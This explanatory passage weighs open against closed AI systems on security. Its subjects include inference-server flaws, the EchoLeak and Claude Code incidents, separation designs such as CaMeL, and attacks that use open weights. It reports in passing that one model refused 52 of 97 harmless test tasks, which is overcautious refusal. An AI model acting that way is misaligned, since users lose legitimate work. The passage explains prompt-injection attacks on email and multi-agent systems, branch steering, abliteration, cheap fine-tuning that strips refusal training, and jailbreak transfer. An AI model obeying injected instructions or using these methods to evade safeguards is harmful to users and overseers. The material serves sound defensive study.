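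Rescorla's case against reporting flaws depends on rediscovery being rare, but it was not rare in SGLang. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* reports that its researchers independently found one of the flaws that Orca published in March, and told the maintainers about it the day before Orca's article appeared. Once researchers have described this kind of error, anyone can search public code for other instances. Keeping the flaws secret would have given SGLang's users little protection, although publishing them without a patch also left users who did not act exposed.

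### A closed assistant attacked from outside

The Aim Labs researchers who found EchoLeak had no such code to search, because Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. But they knew what kind of weakness to look for. Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products. Those products could all read private data, process text from strangers, and send information out. An outsider can often tell from a product's advertised features whether it can do all three, but getting past Copilot's defences was hard.

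Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything. The fix therefore protected every customer once Microsoft applied it, whereas each Llama Stack user had to install the fix that Meta released after 11 days. Microsoft also had a harder problem, because it had to stop a model and several filters from mishandling hostile email, while Meta had to replace a message format.

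Outsiders can examine Meta's repair line by line, but they can test Microsoft's only by trying more attacks. A failed attack doesn't show whether Microsoft removed the underlying weakness or just blocked the published attack. Running the software centrally makes a repair faster to distribute, whether or not the source code is secret. A company that hosted an open-source assistant could update all its customers just as quickly and still let outsiders inspect the change.

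### The accidental release of Claude Code's source

Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that writes and edits software. Customers install it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and normally receive scrambled source code. On 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a file that developers use to translate scrambled code back into the original.

The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, anyone could use the file to reconstruct 1,906 source files, and Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 2025. *Inside Claude Code* puts the total at more than 512,000 lines and reports that people had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) says the leak included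 system prompts and switches for unreleased features. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials.

Engineers soon published descriptions of how the program works and of features that Anthropic had not announced. VentureBeat reports that others used AI tools to rewrite the program in different programming languages. Anthropic asked GitHub to take down the copied code, but GitHub removed more repositories than Anthropic intended, and the company withdrew most of the request.

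Within a day of the leak, according to the security company Trend Micro, criminals had set up fake repositories that claimed to offer the leaked code but contained malware for stealing credentials. They exploited public curiosity and needed no flaw in Claude Code. By coincidence, an attacker had placed malicious versions of axios, a popular package, on npm a few hours before the source map appeared. Teams that installed Claude Code during a three-hour period that night may have received the axios malware. An infection from that day is therefore poor evidence that someone had used the source code to find a flaw.

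A company whose source code leaks this way takes on the main disadvantage of openness without most of its benefits. Attackers can read the code, but outsiders have no public project to submit fixes to, and Anthropic was trying to remove the copies. Outsiders can still report flaws they find, as they could before the leak. The added risk may have been modest, because attackers already had the scrambled program. In the Android tests by Zhang and colleagues, AI agents did only slightly better with the source code than without it.

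A rise in reported flaws after the accident would be hard to explain, even though the same program was closed one day and readable the next, as in a natural experiment. The code became easier to read at the same time as tens of thousands of people became interested in it. Anthropic also keeps changing the program, so some of the flaws reported later would be new.

### Discoverability and the number of flaws

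Published source code can make a known flaw much easier to find again, as it did with the inference servers. Once Oligo had recognised the first unsafe connection as a problem, it could look for similar code elsewhere. Aim Labs also built on earlier discoveries, but anyone looking for the same weakness in another closed assistant must test that assistant separately, without being able to see its defences.

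This difference distorts any comparison of published flaws. The single error that Oligo traced across open servers received four CVE identifiers, one for each project that had registered it by November 2025. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had the same error but no identifier. EchoLeak, the flaw in the closed assistant, received one identifier, although *EchoLeak* describes it as a chain of several bypasses. Counting identifiers therefore gives the open servers four vulnerabilities and the closed assistant one, even though the assistant had more separate weaknesses.

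Closed products can also contain open code. If a vendor had copied the file from vLLM into a closed-source inference server, the server would have had the same flaw, but Oligo could not have found it by reading the vendor's code. The flaw would have counted against vLLM but not the vendor, even if attackers could reach both servers.

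## Modular and monolithic designs

The pickle flaws in inference servers could give an attacker control of the whole machine, because the code that received messages had the same permissions as the rest of the server. In a modular design, that code would have had only the permissions it needed. Good evidence from operating systems supports this approach, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which has no internal barriers for engineers to use.

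### How separation limits a flaw

Suppose the email assistant includes a program that converts PDF attachments to text, and a coding error lets a malicious PDF run code. If the converter is part of one large program, the attacker can read the mailbox and send email. If the converter runs separately, and the operating system lets it only receive a file and return text, the attacker can only return false text. The flaw is equally easy to find in both designs but far less useful to an attacker in the second. The second design follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975 and which says that each program should have only the access it needs.

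Separation also shrinks the trusted computing base, the code whose failure can break the whole system's security. In a monolithic program, every line is part of it. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) uses an optimistic estimate of one bug per 2,000 lines. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 26 million lines would contain about 13,000 bugs, and a 9,000-line core would contain four or five.

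Designers can put checks at the connections between parts. Code between the converter and the rest of the assistant can reject anything except plain text of a limited length. Because this check examines only what the converter returns, it limits the harm even from flaws that nobody has found.

Small parts are also easier to test and verify. A tester can feed the converter millions of malformed PDFs without connecting it to a mailbox or a model. If a part is small enough, engineers can prove mathematically that its code meets its specification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core of about 9,000 lines, did this. According to *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), the original proof took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the code's size. By that rule, a proof for Linux, which is almost 3,000 times as large, would take about 100 million person-years.

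### How many critical Linux flaws separation would have stopped

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Linux is monolithic, so its device drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel, and a flaw in any of them can compromise the whole system. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only basic mechanisms, like memory management and message passing, in the kernel, and the other services run as separate programs with limited permissions.

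Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a critical rating in late 2017. For each one, they imagined a bug-free application running on an operating system that did everything Linux does but was built on seL4. The application needed the network, file storage and the screen. They asked whether an attacker could still use the flaw to read or alter the application's data, or to stop the application from working, and they assumed the worst case. Two of them classified every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, so the table shows the other 112.

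| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Separation alone removes the danger to the application | 33 | 29% |
| A formally verified microkernel also removes it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only disable one service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A miscalculated length let an attacker copy large amounts of data from the network into the kernel's memory. In the microkernel design, the driver could damage only its own memory and communicate with little besides the Wi-Fi service.

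One of the five flaws that separation would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection that also let it rewrite the phone's startup software, so an attacker could take control before the kernel started. Least privilege offers little protection when a part needs a permission that is itself dangerous.

The study's headline figure is that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. But in 38% of cases the attacker could still have read or altered data, so a better measure of the benefit of separation is the 57% of flaws it would have removed or confined to one service. Even the 57% figure assumes that applications are written to treat the services they use as untrusted, for example by encrypting their files, and the researchers acknowledge that most existing applications are not. The scoring of flaws also depends on this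 assumption. The paper's text scores one file-system flaw as a loss of service only, while the full list scores it as a loss of confidentiality and integrity too.

Heiser helped create seL4. The study compared Linux with a hypothetical operating system, so it could count the Linux flaws that the design would have stopped, but not any new ones it would have introduced. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that three commercial microkernel-based systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities.

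Separation also slows a system somewhat, because the parts have to exchange messages. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates a slowdown of about 4% for a program that calls the operating system 61,000 times a second. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement, but it suggests that speed is no longer a strong objection to separation.

### Why a model with tools is monolithic

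Instructions and untrusted text reach a language model in one sequence of tokens. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls this the "original sin" behind prompt injection. Special markers can show where the user's words end and an email begins, but only training makes the model treat the two differently. The model has no equivalent of the hardware protection around an operating system's kernel to stop the email's text from affecting what the model does next.

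The model also generates every tool call as part of this sequence. If it can search the mailbox and send email, any text it reads can influence both actions. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in emails, or add a filter, but Willison argues that these methods work only some of the time, and attackers can keep looking for attacks that get through.

Many large models have internal divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token to reduce computation. But training adjusts the experts and the router together, and the selected experts all add their results to the same internal state, which later layers use. No expert has its own permissions, and the text influences which experts the router selects. An engineer therefore cannot assign strangers' emails to one expert and the power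 to send replies to another. Similarly, the Linux kernel's source code is divided into thousands of files, but the kernel runs with one set of privileges.

### One prompt injection in two designs

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to her manager. One email, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address.

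In a one-model design, the attack can proceed as follows:

1. The model fetches the emails, and their text joins the user's request in its input.
2. It treats the stranger's instruction as part of the task.
3. It searches for the invoice and sends it to the outside address, using permissions it has for legitimate work.
4. It sends the summary to the manager, so the user sees the result she expected.

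Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating planning from reading. A planner model has access to the tools but never sees untrusted text. A reader model sees untrusted text but has no tools. The same attack then goes differently:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes three steps: fetch today's emails, have the reader summarise them, and send the result to the manager.
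2. Ordinary code fetches the emails and passes them to the reader.
3. The reader may follow the stranger's instruction, but it can only produce text.
4. Ordinary code sends that text to the manager without showing it to the planner.

The invoice stays in the mailbox because no step in the plan forwards it. But the stranger can still falsify the summary or insert a request for the manager to approve a payment.

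The separation also fails if the plan takes an important detail from untrusted text. In an example that Willison quotes, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who plants an instruction in the notes can make the reader return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

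Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For a request to remind Maria about a meeting, using the address in her last email, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("Find her address", email)
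send_email(to=address, body="The meeting is tomorrow.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time. It attaches a tag, called a capability, to each value. The tag records where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags. Here the address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. A policy for sending email might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for others.

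CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the reader's output. The tags and policies also restrict which data can reach which tool, but only to the extent that someone writes and maintains suitable policies. Users who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them without checking.

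Untrusted text can still influence which of the planned branches the program follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Because many websites show a cookie notice, the planner includes a step that finds the notice and clicks on it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Following its plan, the agent clicked on the fake notice and went to a website the researchers had chosen.

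The interpreter can also fail to track a value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a program that first marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the mark as secret. A later step can then reveal that the customer is rich. An attacker cannot insert such code through an email, so this gap matters only if the planner writes it.

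They also found a leak outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that reruns the program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers have called for work on one.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. Later tests by other researchers confirm that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks, but also show a major drawback.

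In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL and several other defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. They tested each defence against 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
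| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

In every defence except CapLite, the agent's own model writes something that ordinary code then enforces. With Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes rules or plans that determine what the agent may do, and its mistakes let attacks through. With CaMeL, the model writes the program itself, so a mistake usually makes the task fail. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs.

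CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed themselves, derives its rules from the descriptions of the tools. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, CapLite fixes every action that changes something. It also requires details such as recipients and amounts to appear in the user's request. If the user asks to reply to someone but gives no address, CapLite has to ask for confirmation. Nobody answered such questions in the test, so those tasks counted as failures.

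CaMeL is at a disadvantage with small models because its developers built it mainly for large ones that write code well. But other tests have produced similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59.

Much of the drop in completed tasks comes from CaMeL's policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With the policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as it did with them off. With them off, a few attacks succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so whoever had written the file could again control what the agent did.

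Separating planning from reading blocks many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack required an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan could include what the attacker needed, so the policies mattered.

Tracking where data came from can't make every task safe. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. A forged bill has the same origin as a real one, so a policy based on origin must either block both or allow both.

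CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. However, they ran CaMeL without policies, so the reduction may be larger with them.

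The strongest models also make separation look less necessary on this type of test. Without any added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, while 36% succeeded against GPT-4.1. They warn that this does not show general resistance, because other researchers broke every frontier model they tested by adapting their attacks to the target. A high score on fixed attacks is therefore no substitute for a guarantee, although a company with little at stake might reasonably prefer a strong model alone to a separated design that completes fewer tasks.

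### Design patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that agents built on current models are unlikely to be both general-purpose and reliably safe, so designers should restrict what each agent can do. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this rule to different degrees.

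| Pattern | Restriction | What an injected email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
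| Dual LLM | A planner has the tools and a reader handles untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a planned message |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Not covered, because the pattern targets malicious text in the prompt |

The paper predicts that planning in advance would rarely make an email assistant less useful, because what an email says should seldom affect which actions the assistant takes or in what order. The 2026 tests are less encouraging, but AgentDojo includes tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a file says, and many of the failures came from small models that could not write a working program. A company that sells an assistant for a few common jobs could check the plans for those jobs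 in advance and might lose much less usefulness.

Asking the user to confirm each message is a simpler defence, but it depends on the user noticing the attack. A reply can contain stolen information in characters that don't appear on the screen. Users may also find it hard to check messages on a smartwatch or a voice assistant.

Other defences have similar drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 of them and finds that 33 require extra computation. Most also cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent has just read.

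Agents that operate a computer normally look at the screen before every action, so Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The researchers report that the separated agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task the ordinary agent had completed. It completed 28% on the first attempt.

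### Connections as places for new flaws

The main argument against modular design is that every connection between parts can contain a flaw. A system of n parts can have up to n(n − 1)/2 connections, so six parts can have up to 15. If one of the six acts as a hub that handles every message, there are only five. A hub leaves engineers fewer connections to check, but a flaw in it can affect every part, so it should be small and simple. seL4 and CaMeL's interpreter are hubs of this kind. In many systems with several AI agents, however, the hub is another language model.

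Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that individually secure agents can form an insecure system. They built three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator divided the work between them. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

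The database agent returned the applicants' details and the hidden instruction as untrusted data, which the orchestrator's planner never saw. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence that asked the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated that whole sentence as a trusted request from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Every agent followed its own plan, but the data lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to another.

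The researchers proved that this problem affects any hierarchy of two or more such agents if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents are free to pass on what they receive. At least one possible user request will then let untrusted data into an agent's instructions. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel, and data keep their labels as they move between agents.

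In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Separation therefore prevented far more attacks than the faulty connections let through. But the attacks came from a test designed for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the lost labels would probably succeed more often. In the industrial tasks, the repair reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

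Tools create another kind of connection. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, lets an assistant load tools from outside suppliers, each with a description in ordinary language. Willison warned in April 2025 that the protocol had prompt-injection problems. Planners need the tool descriptions to write their plans, and both CaMeL and CapLite treat the descriptions as trustworthy. A malicious supplier can therefore get an instruction directly to the planner by hiding it in a tool's description, and a separate reader does not protect against this.

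### One model behind many products

Dividing each product into modules does not protect against a weakness in a model that many products share. Suppose a thousand companies build email assistants on the same model. If an attacker finds a wording that reliably makes the model follow instructions in an email, the same wording, with small changes, may work on most of the assistants. Each company's permissions and policies then determine how much damage it suffers. Heartbleed had a similar reach because so many websites used OpenSSL.

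Using the same model in several roles also weakens defences in which one model checks another. Suppose an injected email has a 5% chance of fooling a model. If an independent model checks the result and is also fooled 5% of the time, the attack gets past both in 0.25% of cases. If the same model does both jobs, an email that fools it in one role may also fool it in the other, and the attack could succeed in close to 5% of cases. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee avoids this problem because it does not rely on any model to recognise an attack.

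Using different models helps only if the checker can detect the error. Foerster and colleagues used a second model to check what their reader reported about the screen. They then slightly changed the pixels of an advertisement, which caused the reader to give the wrong location with a plausible explanation, and the second model accepted this answer.

### Publishing some parts and keeping others secret

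In a modular system, the case for open scrutiny is strongest for the parts that enforce the separation. CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code, and its developers published it, so Garby and colleagues could examine how it tracked data and find cases it missed. CaMeL also meets Kerckhoffs's standard, since an attacker who has read all its code still cannot add a step to a plan by sending an email. A company might still keep its list of trusted recipients private, because an attacker could use the list to choose whose account to break into first.

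The two models can also differ in openness. A company might use a closed model as the planner and run an open-weight model on its own computers as the reader. The planner's developer then sees the user's requests but not the emails. However, an attacker can download the reader model and practise attacks on it. The separation in a design like CaMeL makes a weak or well-studied reader less dangerous. An attacker could corrupt the reader's answers or influence which of the plan's branches runs, but could not add new actions.

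Branch steering works best when an attacker can predict the plan, and publishing the planner's system prompt would show attackers which routines the planner uses. Keeping the prompt secret probably adds little protection for common routines, such as closing a cookie notice, because attackers can guess them, but it may add more for a plan specific to one company.

Publishing the parts also makes it easier to find out why an attack failed. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DRIFT stopped every attack on four of the models, but mainly because those models did so little, completing fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the test as one about attacks. An outsider testing a closed assistant could mistake such refusals for protection by its design. With CaMeL's published code, researchers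 could turn the policies off and measure how much protection came from each part.

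## What attackers and defenders gain from published weights

When an email assistant is built on an open-weight model, attackers can download the same model and practise on it. Defenders can study it too.

What attackers gain depends on their aim. Attackers who want help with something the model was trained to refuse can run a private copy and alter it as they like. Altering a private copy doesn't change the model a victim runs, so attackers who want to inject instructions into somebody else's assistant can use the weights only to find an email whose instructions the model will follow. The victim's filters and permissions may still stop the attack.

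### What white-box access adds

White-box access lets an attacker calculate gradients, change the weights, and alter the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026).

A gradient estimates how small changes to a model's input would affect its output, including the chance of a forbidden answer. Suppose an attacker wants to improve a 20-token string by replacing one token, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are about two million possible replacements. A black-box attacker has to test them by querying the model, while an attacker with the weights can use the gradient to roughly rank all of them in one calculation.

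Activations show what happens inside a model before it answers. Researchers can compare the activations for requests the model refuses with those for requests it accepts, and look for a pattern that separates the two. Abliteration removes such a pattern, so the model largely stops refusing without further training.

A private copy also removes limits on searching for flaws. Zingg and colleagues point out that rate limits, output filters and monitoring protect closed models but not downloaded ones. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who lost access after 20 attempts would succeed 18% of the time. With 300 attempts on a private copy, that would rise to 95%. Zingg and colleagues think that finding flaws in language models depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may have more reason than defenders to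 use it.

Access to the weights helps little with some attacks. Zingg and colleagues report that attempts to find out whether a particular text was in the training data work only slightly better on open-weight models than on closed ones.

### How much the weights improve an attack

Zingg and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks outperformed the best black-box ones. But the advantage must be small if prompts alone can already get past a model's refusals. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro using only its developer's online interface. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three simple attacks then succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain. They took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and the quickest reused a jailbreak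 posted for an earlier DeepSeek model. Access to the weights could hardly have raised these rates, although it would have let the attacker work unobserved.

Other open-weight models resist prompts better. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested one for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI calls such results a lower bound on misuse because its testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights. An attacker who wanted answers to these requests would have gained much more from GLM-5.2's weights than from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved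 building working exploits, so an attacker needed neither a jailbreak nor the weights for those.

Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to the value of white-box access. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes a white-box attack on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. For requests about cyberattacks, the attack's success rate rose from 39.8% to 69.1% when the researchers allowed up to three tries per request, so a gap that large between two attacks could come from the number of tries alone. The researchers did not compare their results with black-box rates, partly because other papers define success differently.

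### Removing safety training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, and it can undo earlier training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and others who needed only about 100 examples. Newer models seem to be not much harder to alter this way. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues spent $500 fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 in 2026 and cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%.

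In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of attacks that alter the model. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

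For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Two of the nine alterations used harmless training data. These also raised the scores, though by less. A company that fine-tunes its email assistant on old correspondence could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

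The 10% limit matters because an altered model can agree to every request and still be of little use. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can lower the quality of a model's answers, but that removing the internal pattern behind refusals does not. It also reports that larger models have more dangerous abilities to recover. Zingg and colleagues note that fine-tuning cannot increase a model's abilities without limit, so attackers mostly recover what the model learned in its original training.

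Some closed models have the same weakness, because their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. But a developer that runs a fine-tuning service, unlike one that has published its weights, can screen the examples, repair the model afterwards or stop offering fine-tuning. Screening is imperfect, because attackers can disguise harmful examples or mix a few of them into harmless data.

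### Tamper-resistant training and filtered data

The only defences that stay with a published model are those built into its weights. Several methods imitate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make the real attack less effective. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the resulting models. No defence both withstood all the attacks and left the model useful.

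Four of the seven methods (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) barely changed the average harm score after malicious attacks on the two models trained to follow instructions. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the two Llama models, whose scores on the general test fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but attacks on these models still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. The best known method, TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Hossain and colleagues also attacked a defended model that TAR's developers had published. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

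The defences did better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences tested in this way kept any model's harm score below 0.82. Such methods may prevent accidents but don't stop a determined attacker.

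An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes tests of TAR and another defence, SEAM, against abliteration and an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The attacks succeeded in 16% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests.

Filtering instead removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses. The project's paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. They beat the other defences in every comparison except one, in which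 attacks on the activations were surprisingly effective. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

These results come from the developers of the method. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands of steps, while tests by other teams have confirmed only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues themselves tested refusal training, not filtering. A filtered model can also still use information in its prompt, so someone who already has the missing documents may be able to supply them there.

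Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities before releasing them in late 2026, and that another, Alibaba, withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. But Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, notes that Moonshot's model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber-related data. Knowledge of how to attack software may be harder to filter out than knowledge of biology, because attacks draw on the same skills as ordinary programming.

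### Attacks that work on more than one model

Attackers who lack a model's weights can still practise on a similar model whose weights are published. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open models to construct strings of tokens that made those models answer forbidden requests. In what researchers call transfer, some of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, whose gradients outsiders could not calculate.

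Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that how well a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends on how well it works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They could increase transfer by training an open model to imitate the target model, using only the target's answers to harmless questions, which a filter for harmful requests isn't meant to block.

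Attacks found on open models work on some current models better than others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that the largest open model tested was substantially less vulnerable to attacks found on other open models, and it recommends using larger open models to develop attacks meant to work on other models. Attacks found on one open model had mixed success when the researchers sent them unchanged to closed frontier models. If an open model's size and its similarity to the target both affect whether attacks transfer, closed models may become more vulnerable as open models catch up with them.

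An attack method can transfer between models even when the exact prompt does not. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) presents four attacks on models that reason in writing before they answer. One needs gradients, one needs formatting details that come with open weights, and two need only prompts. The researchers tried the prompt-only attacks on closed models with 100 harmful requests. Success rates reached 65% on the small GPT-5.4-nano and 38% on Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant model. The gradient attack cannot run on these closed models, so withholding the weights blocked at least one of the four attacks.

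A closed model may also keep most of its capabilities when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. However, most of those jailbreaks do not get past the filters that now protect the models.

Defenders can also make use of attacks that transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explores a safeguard that uses small models to check a prompt before it reaches the main model. If many attacks that work on large models also work on small ones, a small model's response can provide a warning that takes little compute.

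### What defenders gain

According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from studying open-weight models and later applying that work to closed ones. A downloaded model stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on it, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it at any time without telling users.

Researchers found the failures of tamper-resistant training by attacking published weights. Other teams had released the weights of five defended versions of Llama 3, so Hossain and colleagues could attack the exact models those teams had described. They also published their testing code, so developers can try the same attacks on a new defence before announcing it. As Linus's Law predicts, outsiders found faults that the original teams had missed, but no repair so far stops the full attack.

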